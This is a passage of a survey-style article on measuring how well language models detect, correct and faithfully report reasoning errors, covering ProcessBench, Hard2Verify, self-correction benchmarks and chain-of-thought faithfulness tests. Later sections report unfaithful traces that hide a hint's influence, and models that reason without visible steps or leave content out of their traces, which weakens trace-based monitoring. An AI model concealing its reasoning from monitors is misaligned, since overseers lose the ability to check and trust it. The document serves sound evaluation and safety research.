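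Low accuracy on flawed solutions should also be compared with the accuracy of guessing. Guessing can locate some errors in *ProcessBench* because its solutions tend to go wrong early and have a limited number of steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that guessing from position alone locates between 19% and 23% of the first errors in three parts of the test. The small model Qwen2.5-7B located 52% in GSM8K but only 33% in Omni-MATH, where guessing locates 22.5%.

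### From BIG-Bench Mistake to Hard2Verify

In 2023, Tyen and colleagues published BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of annotated PaLM 2 traces. They found that models were worse at locating mistakes than at fixing them once located, which gave later researchers a reason to test location separately. But the traces covered only short puzzles and came from one model, so researchers couldn't use them to learn how well verifiers would handle harder problems or other styles of writing.

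ProcessBench tested both language models and process reward models. The reasoning model o1-mini did best in the original study, with an average score of 87.9 over the benchmark's four parts. The open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Process reward models did worse. One trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5, and one trained on the sampled labels of Math-Shepherd scored 31.5.

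MR-Ben, also from 2024, widened the range of subjects by drawing on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many fields. People labelled the steps of solutions written by models. Pandit and colleagues class the questions as easy and the models that wrote the solutions as weak by 2025 standards.

PRMBench (2025) was built from correct solutions in PRM800K. A language model inserted errors of chosen types, and people then checked the results. This allows a separate score for each type of error. According to the survey *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.4 for soundness but only 62.9 for simplicity, the category for problems such as redundant steps. Pandit and colleagues point out that inserted errors may look different from the ones models make on their own. A verifier could do well on PRMBench by detecting sentences that don't fit their surroundings.

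Hard2Verify (2025) returned to natural errors, this time from much stronger models. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They kept 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, and human experts spent over 500 hours labelling every step. Most of the problems (78.5%) require an open-ended answer such as a proof, so the verifier can't just compare a number with one it remembers. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, relies on an earlier one, or uses a result without enough justification. By this strict standard, 780 of the steps are wrong.

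The F1 score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same kind of task in Hard2Verify. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Llama's two accuracies average 49.4%, so an F1 of 2.5 implies that one was about 98% and the other about 1%. Weak verifiers in the study marked almost every step as correct, so Llama was probably accepting nearly everything, though there was little sign of this in its ProcessBench score.

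GPT-5 had the best score on Hard2Verify for finding the first error in a solution, 69.7. When Pandit and colleagues had it label every step instead and took the first one it marked as wrong, the score rose to 75.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained ten points from the same change, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B lost almost twelve. A difference of a few points between two published results may therefore come from the instructions given to the models.

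### The newest scores

The newest ProcessBench results are lower than the 87.9 that o1-mini scored in 2024. In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with extended reasoning switched on. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 81.0 and GPT-5.5 80.1. These models are unlikely to be worse at mathematics than o1-mini. The two studies may have used different instructions, and the newer models may flag gaps that the experts accepted.

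The same paper provides some support for the second explanation. It also introduces a test of 3,595 solutions in science and logic. On the flawed solutions in that test, GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning named a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of cases, and missed the error or named a later step in 18.1%. Most of its failures were therefore premature objections, but experts would have to read the objections to determine whether they were wrong.

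Judging by these scores, only the easiest part of ProcessBench, GSM8K, is nearly solved, since o1-mini already scored 93.2 on it. ProcessBench as a whole, Hard2Verify and PRMBench are not close to solved. The highest overall PRMBench score reported in *GPRM* is 74.6. These results cover models from the spring of 2026 and earlier, so the best current models may well do better. Telling whether a solution contains any error, without locating it, is closer to being solved. GPT-5 scored 89.5 on this task in Hard2Verify.

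Good results in mathematics don't carry over fully to other subjects. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4 in mathematics but averaged 64.4 on the science and logic test, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.4. Training on other material may help. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) trained verifiers on planning puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a program can rate every move. One of their models averaged 28.8 on the science and logic test, slightly more than the 26.5 averaged by a mathematics model of the same size.

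### What a first-error score leaves out

Zheng and colleagues labeled only the first error because it is debatable whether later steps count as correct. This also saves work, but the labels leave out information about the rest of the solution.

The most obvious omission is any second, independent error. A verifier that identifies the error in step 2 of the pencil trace gets full marks whether or not it also detects that 170 − 40 is not 140. Later repairs don't count either. Gan and colleagues criticise the same limitation in some methods for training process reward models.

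A verifier can also mistake a detour for an error if it can't access the later steps. In the *GPRM* study, Zhang and colleagues compared verifiers with and without that access. Without the later steps, the verifier located 49.2% of first errors and chose the wrong step in 37.6% of cases. With them, it chose the wrong step in 15.7% of cases. Exploratory steps that the solution later justified accounted for much of the difference.

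A single label can also deny credit to a defensible answer. If a flawed proof has a gap, one expert may place the error at the claim in step 4 and another at its use in step 6, but only one answer earns credit. *ProcessBench* reduces this problem by discarding solutions on which experts couldn't agree, but can't remove it, since many of the solutions it kept needed a fourth or fifth expert. The test is fair, however, when it counts a false alarm against a verifier that rejects a valid but unexpected method, such as adding 9 × 15 and 3 × 15 instead of working out 12 × 15 directly.

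Because there are only two possible verdicts, the verifier can also easily reach the right one for the wrong reason. *FaithSieve* (2026) describes a method for checking proofs with the help of formal evidence. Using it, GPT-5.4 recognised 189 of 197 flawed Olympiad proofs as flawed (96%) but found the first error in only 146 (74%). *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, has a similar gap. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview labelled 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

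Identifying the step that contains the error is stronger evidence, but the model's reason can still be wrong. A verifier might reject "12 × 15 = 170" because it thinks the school has 11 boxes. Zhou and colleagues read the explanations that the small model Qwen3-8B gave on ProcessBench and found that many seemed to justify a verdict the model had already reached. It tended to restate the faulty calculation without redoing it when it missed an error, and to present a matter of style as a mistake when it rejected a sound step.

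A stricter test requires the model to explain what is wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) grades proof checking at three levels. At the first, the model only judges whether the proof is correct, and at the third it must also explain where and how a wrong proof fails. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored almost the same at the first level (0.98 and 0.97), but at the third Gemini scored 0.93 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.75.

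### Accuracy and consistency in judging proofs

A verifier can also give different verdicts on the same proof from one run to the next. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and consistency in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* They used three sets of Olympiad-level proofs written by models and graded by people. The verifier had to say whether each proof was completely correct, but did not have to identify a faulty step. They measured accuracy as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs. They measured consistency by running each verifier three times with the same instructions and calculating the share of proofs on which all three verdicts matched.

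Balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets and three sets of instructions, ranged from 76.6% for the small open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were up to about 10% less accurate than the frontier models, but up to about 25% less consistent. Most of the gap in accuracy came from the smaller models accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes copied the faulty argument and approved it, or supplied a missing argument themselves without noting that the proof lacked it.

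A verifier can be consistent without being accurate. One that accepts every proof is perfectly consistent but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. Together, the two measures give some indication of whether repeated runs will help. If a verifier is right 75% of the time and its mistakes are independent from run to run, three verdicts on the same proof will all match only 0.75³ + 0.25³ = 44% of the time. On one dataset, Qwen3.5-35B had a balanced accuracy of 75.5% and a consistency of 76.8%. Most of its mistakes must have recurred, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that appears in every run.

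This fits a result from Hard2Verify, by Pandit and colleagues. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short checks by the model gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement, but letting the model reason for longer raised its score for labelling steps from 59.7 to 70.9.

Naik and colleagues had more success with varied instructions. They combined twelve checks per proof. Five used a general grading instruction, and seven told the model to look for particular weaknesses, such as misused theorems. A proof passed if at least eight of the twelve checks accepted it. This raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy on the same dataset from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency to 92.0%. They conclude that frontier models are not essential for checking proofs. The result supports this for judging whether competition proofs are correct, though each proof requires twelve checks. It doesn't show whether the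 smaller models rejected proofs for the right reasons.

Instructions affected the accuracy of frontier models too. One strict, step-by-step set lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, mainly because the model rejected more correct proofs. A published accuracy therefore reflects both the model and the instructions it was given.

### Errors in research papers

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a test from research papers rather than competition problems, which are short and have known solutions. They searched the preprint server arXiv for mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had later admitted to a mistake in a particular lemma, theorem or proposition. One author, for example, wrote that a lemma's proof was incorrect and that the main result might not be true. After checking the candidates by hand,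 the researchers had 100 papers with 109 known errors, which they named ArxivMathGradingBench.

The verifier receives a whole paper and lists the locations of suspected errors. Another model then decides whether each location matches that of a known error. The researchers compared a verifier that reads the original paper with their own method, which first rewrites the proofs as small modules. Each module states its premises, conclusion and connecting argument in ordinary language, and the verifier checks one module at a time.

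Their method found more errors, but the test remained hard. They ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times with each approach and pooled everything it flagged. Both approaches still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Both also flagged several places per paper that matched no known error. Some of these may be real but undisclosed mistakes, so the exact rate of false alarms is unknown. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and a stronger one would probably miss fewer errors.

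A second test in the same paper, FirstProofGradingBench, requires a model to locate each error and correctly explain why it is wrong. It uses 16 research-level proofs written by AI systems, with 24 errors that expert referees had described. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors when it read the proofs as they stood and 66% with the modules. In both cases, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's. The difference is only about three errors, so it is weak evidence that the modules help. The scores are better evidence that a strong model still misses many errors that a referee would find.

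### Is checking easier than solving?

Many researchers expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one, because the verifier only has to follow an existing argument. If they are right, a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Naik and colleagues found only a small gap in accuracy between small and frontier models at checking, which supports this view because the same models differ much more in their ability to solve hard problems.

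Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each check their own solutions. For each problem, the researchers compared the share of steps that the model had written correctly with the share that it labelled correctly. The share labelled correctly was higher on nearly all problems, which the researchers take as a sign that checking a solution tends to be easier than writing one.

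However, the comparison favours checking. If a model writes ten steps, six of them correct, and then approves all ten, the share of steps it labels correctly equals the share it wrote correctly, even though it hasn't detected a single error. The share labelled correctly will be higher for any model that flags more incorrect steps than correct ones. The result shows that the models had some ability to find errors, but not that finding all of them is easier than writing a correct proof.

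Other evidence suggests that a verifier needs much of the ability of a solver. In Hard2Verify, models ranked roughly the same as verifiers as they did at solving hard problems. The experts who labelled ProcessBench also worked more slowly and less accurately when they were unsure how to solve a problem. But solving ability isn't enough. Barkallah and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Gemini Deep Think, which performed at gold-medal level in the 2025 IMO, was only 50% accurate when it graded IMO proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares the errors that models make in their own proofs with those they overlook in other proofs, and concludes that a model that avoids a type of error may still fail to spot it.

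How much easier it is to check a solution than to find one also depends on how the solution is written. A program can check a formal proof, however hard it was to find. A proof in ordinary language leaves steps out, so the verifier has to decide whether each gap is harmless, which may mean proving the missing part. Checking is probably easier than solving when the solution is fully written out and the verifier only has to give a verdict. It may be little or no easier when the proof is long and has gaps, and the verifier must find and explain each error.

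## Testing whether a model notices its own errors while reasoning

The verifiers in *ProcessBench* read finished solutions, mostly by other models. In ordinary use, a reasoning model has to find its own errors while it is still writing, such as going back to correct "12 × 15 = 170" before it gives an answer. Researchers test this in two ways. They can collect traces that models wrote without interference and count the revisions. These traces contain the model's own errors, but someone has to find them first. Researchers can also plant an error by inserting a known mistake into a trace, then see what the model does next. This tells them exactly what to look for, although the model didn't make the mistake itself.

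### Revisions in natural traces

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. They ran eight models of very different sizes on five sets of mathematics problems, from the fairly easy Math500 to the AIME, and collected 3,427 traces from each model. The models made more attempts per problem on the small sets, with 32 for each AIME question and one for each Math500 question.

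A long trace often reaches an answer several times. Kang and colleagues had another language model mark every line where the trace arrived at a value for the quantity in the question, which they called a candidate answer. The marking model had to recognise what the question asked for but didn't have to solve it. People checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. The first candidate appeared at about the same place in the traces when a different marking model or different instructions were used.

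The text between one candidate answer and the next counts as one reflection. A program compares each candidate with the answer key. A reflection is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, whether right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. The remaining reflections change a right answer to a wrong one or one wrong answer to another. If a model working on the pencil problem writes the candidates 18.6, 20, 20 and 20, its trace has one corrective reflection and two confirmatory ones.

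Over 90% of all reflections were confirmatory, and the pattern held for every model and problem set. Corrective reflections usually made up less than 2%. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The models also reflected more on easier problems. Their first candidate answer appeared earlier on Math500 than on the AIME, and more candidates followed it. Kang and colleagues conclude that the amount of reflection is poorly matched to difficulty. This may be partly because a short derivation is quick to repeat. However, a model that checks most where it is least likely to be wrong will find few errors per check.

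The small share of corrective reflections can understate a model's ability to correct itself, since only wrong answers can be corrected. Suppose 80 of 100 first answers are right and 83 final answers are. The gain is only three points, but the model has corrected at least 3 of its 20 wrong answers, or 15%. This recovery rate is a better measure of the ability to correct than the gain. Repeated confirmation also lowers the share of corrective reflections. In the pencil example, the model fixed its only wrong answer, yet only one reflection in three was corrective.

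The method also misses every correction a model makes before its first candidate answer. A model that writes "12 × 15 = 170, wait, 180" and then works through to 20 has caught its error, but the study would record only the 20. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues found that most errors in the traces they analysed had no connection to the final answer, so models probably drop many of their mistakes. *First Try Matters* is good evidence that models rarely change an answer once they have written it down, but much weaker evidence about how often they correct an intermediate step.

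### What a confirming check is worth

A check that leaves the answer unchanged can still be a good reason to trust it. Suppose a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, and it works each problem again by a different method. The second result matches a right first answer 95% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. When the two results match, the chance that the answer is right is

0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 = 97%

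If the model merely repeats its first calculation, so that it matches a wrong answer 90% of the time, a match raises the chance that the answer is correct only from 80% to 81%. Repeated and independent calculations both count as confirmatory checks. To distinguish them, an assessor has to see whether the model used a different method, such as adding 9 × 15 and 3 × 15 instead of multiplying 12 by 15 again.

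Traces that mostly confirm an earlier answer also make good training data. Kang and colleagues cut traces off at different points, from the first candidate answer to the sixth, and trained two small models on equal amounts of text from each version. Training on traces with six candidate answers gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and correcting wrong answers through later reflection accounted for only 0.3.

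Stopping a model during inference once it had produced a few plausible candidate answers reduced token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. This loss is comparable to the whole gain from reflection, so some of the omitted text would probably have been useful.

### Why counting "wait" does not measure correction

Counting words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" is much easier than extracting answers, but it is an unreliable way to detect self-correction. A model may write "wait, let me double-check" and then run a check that changes nothing, and it can replace 170 with 180 without using any such word.

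How often a model writes words like "wait" also depends on the text it learned from. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted these words in fine-tuning datasets. The typical example in datasets for ordinary chat models contained none. In two large sets of traces written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 per trace. A model trained on such traces will write "wait" often, whether or not it has become better at finding mistakes.

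In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) separately counted how often models restarted their answers and how often those restarts succeeded. They asked models to explain everyday and technical subjects, and pushed them off topic by altering their internal activity as they wrote. Llama-3.3-70B, asked about calculating probabilities but pushed towards text about body positions, began with standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. An LLM judge split each response at such phrases and scored every attempt from 0 to 100.

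Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses. In 3.8% of all responses, it restarted and its last attempt scored higher than its first, so about half of the restarts helped. Adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the restart rate to 31.7%, and about half still helped. The researchers also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on artificial examples of self-correction. It restarted more often afterwards, but its success at correction didn't change, so counting restarts alone would have made the training look effective.

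Drifting off topic differs from making a calculation error, so the exact rates may not carry over to mathematics. In mathematics too, though, an assessor should report both how often a model goes back and how often going back helps. Even these two numbers leave out corrections the model makes without saying so, because the judge looked only for explicit phrases.

### Planting the same error in two places

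A model may leave an error uncorrected because it can't recognise the error, or because it fails to recognise it despite being able to. Tsui designed *Self-Correction Bench* to separate these explanations. The benchmark tests each error twice, once in the user's message and once at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own answer, lack of knowledge can't be the reason.

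The blind spot measures the gap between the two:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the error in its own text / accuracy after the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the correct final answer despite the error. If accuracy is 80% when the error is the user's and 28% when it is the model's own, the blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%.

The benchmark has three parts. The first has 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the second, GPT-4.1 inserted errors into 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems. The third has 448 solutions from PRM800K with real errors by a language model. Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Larger closed models can have the problem too, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Most closed models can't be tested, however, because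 their developers don't let users write the beginning of the model's answer.

Appending the word "Wait" to the planted error, with no further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would lower a blind spot of 64.5% to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Tsui concludes that the models could already correct these errors but rarely did so because their training data contained so few corrections.

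That is a reasonable reading of the results, but "Wait" is also a hint that something may be wrong, and a model that needs the hint hasn't noticed the error on its own. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so the 89.3% doesn't show how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon correct work. An assessor who wants to use the word in practice would also have to test it on correct solutions.

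The ratio also doesn't show how accurate the model is. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 40% has the same blind spot as one whose accuracy falls from 10% to 5%. A model that never reaches the right answer when the error is in the user's message has a blind spot of zero by definition, the same as a model that corrects every error in both places. The blind spot therefore needs to be reported with both accuracies.

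### Giving the same error different sources

Chat systems divide a model's input into blocks and label each with a role, such as the user, the model itself or a tool. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested how much this label affects whether a model notices an error. They placed a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's own reasoning and told the model to review its work. The other conditions kept the same instruction but added an exact copy of the claim, labeled as a user message (with or without "Wait," in front), the output of a calculator, or an entry in the system's stored memory.

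The test covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. A model got credit only if it explicitly named the wrong claim and rejected it. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model did this, for seven of the 12 combinations.

| Model and task | Own reasoning only | Copy from the user | Copy from a calculator | Copy from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
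| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated logic puzzles | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics (reasoning model) | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, mathematics (reasoning model) | 53 | 50 | 53 | 83 |

Adding a copy with an outside label raised explicit correction significantly in 10 of the 12 combinations, by 23 to 93 points with the most effective label. No label worked best in every combination. Llama almost never challenged a wrong product that seemed to come from a calculator, but it rejected the same product in 87% of cases when the product came from memory.

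With 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ±18 points. The jump from 0 to 87 is far too large to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the difference between 83 and 90 for GPT-4o, and the apparent gain for gpt-oss-20B was not statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the label accounts for most of the failure to correct errors, but their comparison also changes how often and where the wrong claim appears. In the first condition, it appears once, inside the reasoning. In the others, it appears a second time, by itself, next to an instruction to review. The copy may simply direct the model to the error, which also helped in the experiments by Tyen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues checked this with Qwen2.5-72B by setting the copy apart with brackets or tags that didn't name a role. Setting it apart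 explained some of the gain, and the role label added more.

The models also often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim. The outside label mainly led them to report the error and did not make their final answers more accurate. Tsui's test, by contrast, scores only the final answer, whether or not the model mentions the error. That measure is more useful to someone who only uses the answer, but someone who reads the trace to decide whether to trust it needs the explicit correction, because a false statement that the model has silently bypassed looks the same as one it still relies on.

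### Are planted errors like a model's own?

Critics can object that a model's response to a planted error, which it didn't make, reveals little about how it handles its own mistakes. Tsui planted errors because any error a model makes and leaves in its answer is one it failed to correct there. The model's accuracy at correcting such errors in its own text would therefore always be zero, making the blind spot formula useless.

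Tsui tested natural errors in another way, by presenting models with mistakes from their own earlier answers as if someone else had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these mistakes, which supports the claim that some errors go uncorrected only because of where they appear. But the models still missed about nine in ten. The average blind spot of 64.5% applies to planted errors, many of which a model can easily correct in someone else's text, so it doesn't mean that a model would correct 64.5% of its ordinary mistakes if it read its work as someone else's.

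A planted error may be easier for a model to correct than one it made itself, because the cause of the error is absent. A model that writes 12 × 15 = 170 because it multiplies badly may well get 170 again when it checks, whereas a model that multiplies well will probably correct a planted 170 to 180. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar difference with off-topic text. When they gave Llama-3.3-70B an off-topic beginning but left its internal activity alone, the model restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of these restarts succeeded. When the alteration that produces off-topic text was active, it restarted in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of these restarts succeeded.

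Planted errors are better for comparing models, because every model faces the same mistakes, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many errors a model will catch in use. To estimate that, an assessor can have experts mark the first error in each of the model's own traces, cut the trace off just after it, and let the model continue several times. The share of continuations that repair the error is a fairer estimate, but this method requires expert labels like those in *ProcessBench*, made separately for every model.

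### Does the trace reflect the computation?

An assessor can use a trace to learn how a model reached its answer only if the trace is faithful to the computation that produced the answer. A model might have memorized the answer to the pencil problem, 20, and then written four correct steps that lead to it. That trace would be unfaithful, but an assessor couldn't detect that by checking the arithmetic. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes too.

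*Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models by cutting traces short, adding mistakes and rewording the text. In the pencil problem, an assessor could stop a correct trace after "9 + 3 = 12 boxes" and ask for the answer. If the model still gives 20, it didn't need to write the other steps. The assessor could also change the first step to "9 + 3 = 13 boxes". A model that relies on this step should end with 155 ÷ 7, or about 22.1. Rewording tests whether the model depends on the meaning of the steps or on their exact phrasing.

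Tests of self-correction and tests of faithfulness can both insert an error into the model's reasoning trace, but researchers interpret the result differently in each. If the model still answers 20 after reading "13 boxes", this counts as a success in a test of self-correction, but in a test of faithfulness it counts as a sign that the trace had little influence on the answer.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
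|---|---|---|
| The model points out the error | It corrected the error | It noticed the error but didn't repair the reasoning |
| The model doesn't mention the error | It corrected the error silently or ignored the trace | It followed the error, or went wrong in another way |

Chen and colleagues observed right answers given without any mention of the error. These fall in the lower left cell, where the result can't show whether the model corrected the error or ignored the trace. Researchers should therefore record whether the model mentions the error as well as whether its answer is right.

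Removing steps from a reasoning trace also reduces the computation available to the model, because each token adds some even if the text is irrelevant. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to answer competition mathematics problems without visible reasoning. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised its accuracy by 12.4 points, from a baseline of 77.1%. If accuracy falls when an assessor removes a step, the model may have needed only the extra computation, not the step's content. A sound test compares the shortened trace with one in which neutral text of the same length replaces the missing steps.

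The position of a step matters too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a finding that corrupting a step stops affecting the answer somewhere between 70% and 85% of the way through a trace. This fits the confirmatory reflections that Kang and colleagues counted. The model has usually reached its answer by then, so a late check can be a real second calculation and still not change the answer.

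In the other main test, researchers ask a question once without a hint and once with one, such as "a teacher thinks the answer is 24". If the model changes its answer from 20 to 24, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint.

hint disclosure = traces that mention the hint / traces whose answer changed to the hinted one

If 40 of 200 answers switch to the hinted one and 8 of the reasoning traces for those 40 mention the hint, the disclosure rate is 20%. Some answers would have changed on a second run anyway, so careful researchers also repeat the question without the hint.

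Published results vary widely. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites tests from 2025 in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 study by Young, in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open models and depended more on how a model was trained than on its size. The spread comes partly from real differences between models and partly from how researchers decide whether a trace mentions using a hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines how sensitive the results are to the classifier used for this decision.

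The kind of hint can matter even more. *Lie to Me* reports that Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles, and that the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. DeepSeek-R1 would therefore look almost perfectly faithful in a test with only harmful hints and almost completely unfaithful in one with only helpful hints. The low figure is partly ambiguous, though, because a model that would have found the right answer anyway may not have used the helpful hint, in which case failing to mention it isn't unfaithful.

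A study cited in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reported that ordinary reinforcement learning on correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady, so the drop did not show in the final answers.

Other researchers look inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes one method that makes a model forget the knowledge behind a single step and checks whether the answer changes. Others compare the written steps with the model's internal activity. The same paper reports that training a model to score better on one measure of faithfulness doesn't consistently improve its scores on others. A single faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they changed, which cases they counted and who or what judged the traces.

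### When the reasoning is not written down

Nwadike and colleagues argue that a model has to write out steps to continue a long search. By late 2026, the newest models could do far more before having to write anything.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems without writing any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier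 models. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not measurements of how long the models took.

The LessWrong post used a wider range of tasks, comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.5 on 37 benchmarks. These are some of the accuracies without visible reasoning.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM1K) | 84 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
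| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

The post estimates GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon at between 8 minutes and 1 hour, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a human that long. The range is wide because the model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to locate the point where it starts to fail. To get an estimate, the team added ten imaginary benchmarks with long tasks and assumed that the model would fail all of them. Readers objected to this assumption. The estimate was 9.2 minutes when the team instead left out the benchmarks that the model had nearly solved. Even the low end of the range is striking, because the same team had earlier forecast that the time horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

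OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models got better at reasoning without a written trace when their base model, the version before fine-tuning, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text more accurately. Some architecture changes had the same effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with perplexity. Developers lower perplexity because it makes models better in general, so this ability will probably keep growing even if nobody aims for it.

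OpenAI also measured how well a model can control the content of its trace when instructed to, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this control. AISI tested the same ability by asking models to leave certain content out. 凤凰网 reports that newer models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to keep doing it in traces of tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. The tests do show that when a trace doesn't mention some information, an assessor can't take that as proof that the model didn't use it.

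Reasoning traces are still worth reading. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that longer traces make a model's behaviour easier to judge, and that a monitor with access to the trace does far better than one that sees only actions and final outputs. But trace-based scores cover a shrinking and unrepresentative part of what models do. If a model immediately answers "20", a grader has no steps to grade, no first error to locate and no revisions to count.

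The share of reasoning traces that contain an error can rise even when a newer model is no worse at anything. Suppose an older model writes out its reasoning for 100 problems. Errors appear in 3 of the 60 traces for easy problems (5%) and 12 of the 40 for hard ones (30%), so 15% of all traces are flawed. A newer model makes the same errors on the hard problems but solves the easy ones without writing out its reasoning. It produces only 40 traces, 12 of which are flawed, so the rate doubles to 30%.

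Assessors can avoid this mistake by comparing models only on problems for which both wrote a trace, and by reporting how many problems they left out. They can also measure accuracy on the same problems with and without visible reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scores 97% on school arithmetic without a trace, so a trace on such a problem may contribute little to the answer, even if its steps are sound. Traces are more informative on problems the model fails to solve without them, because the written steps are more likely to have contributed to the answer.

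## Measuring what a second pass does to the answers

Researchers can study how a second pass changes a model's answers without grading any reasoning. They ask the model questions with known answers, have it revise each answer, and check the original and revised answers against the key. This requires no step labels and works even when the model writes no visible steps. Most of these studies test intrinsic self-correction.

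### Four transitions and two rates

Each question goes through one of four transitions. The counts below are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 school arithmetic problems in the GSM8K test set. They come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a September 2026 study of 29 models.

| First answer | Revised answer | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 186 |
| Right | Wrong | 44 |
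| Wrong | Right | 381 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 708 |

The recovery rate, R, is the share of initially wrong answers that the revision makes right. The harm rate, H, is the share of initially right answers that the revision makes wrong.

R = 381 / (381 + 708) = 35.0%

H = 44 / (186 + 44) = 19.1%

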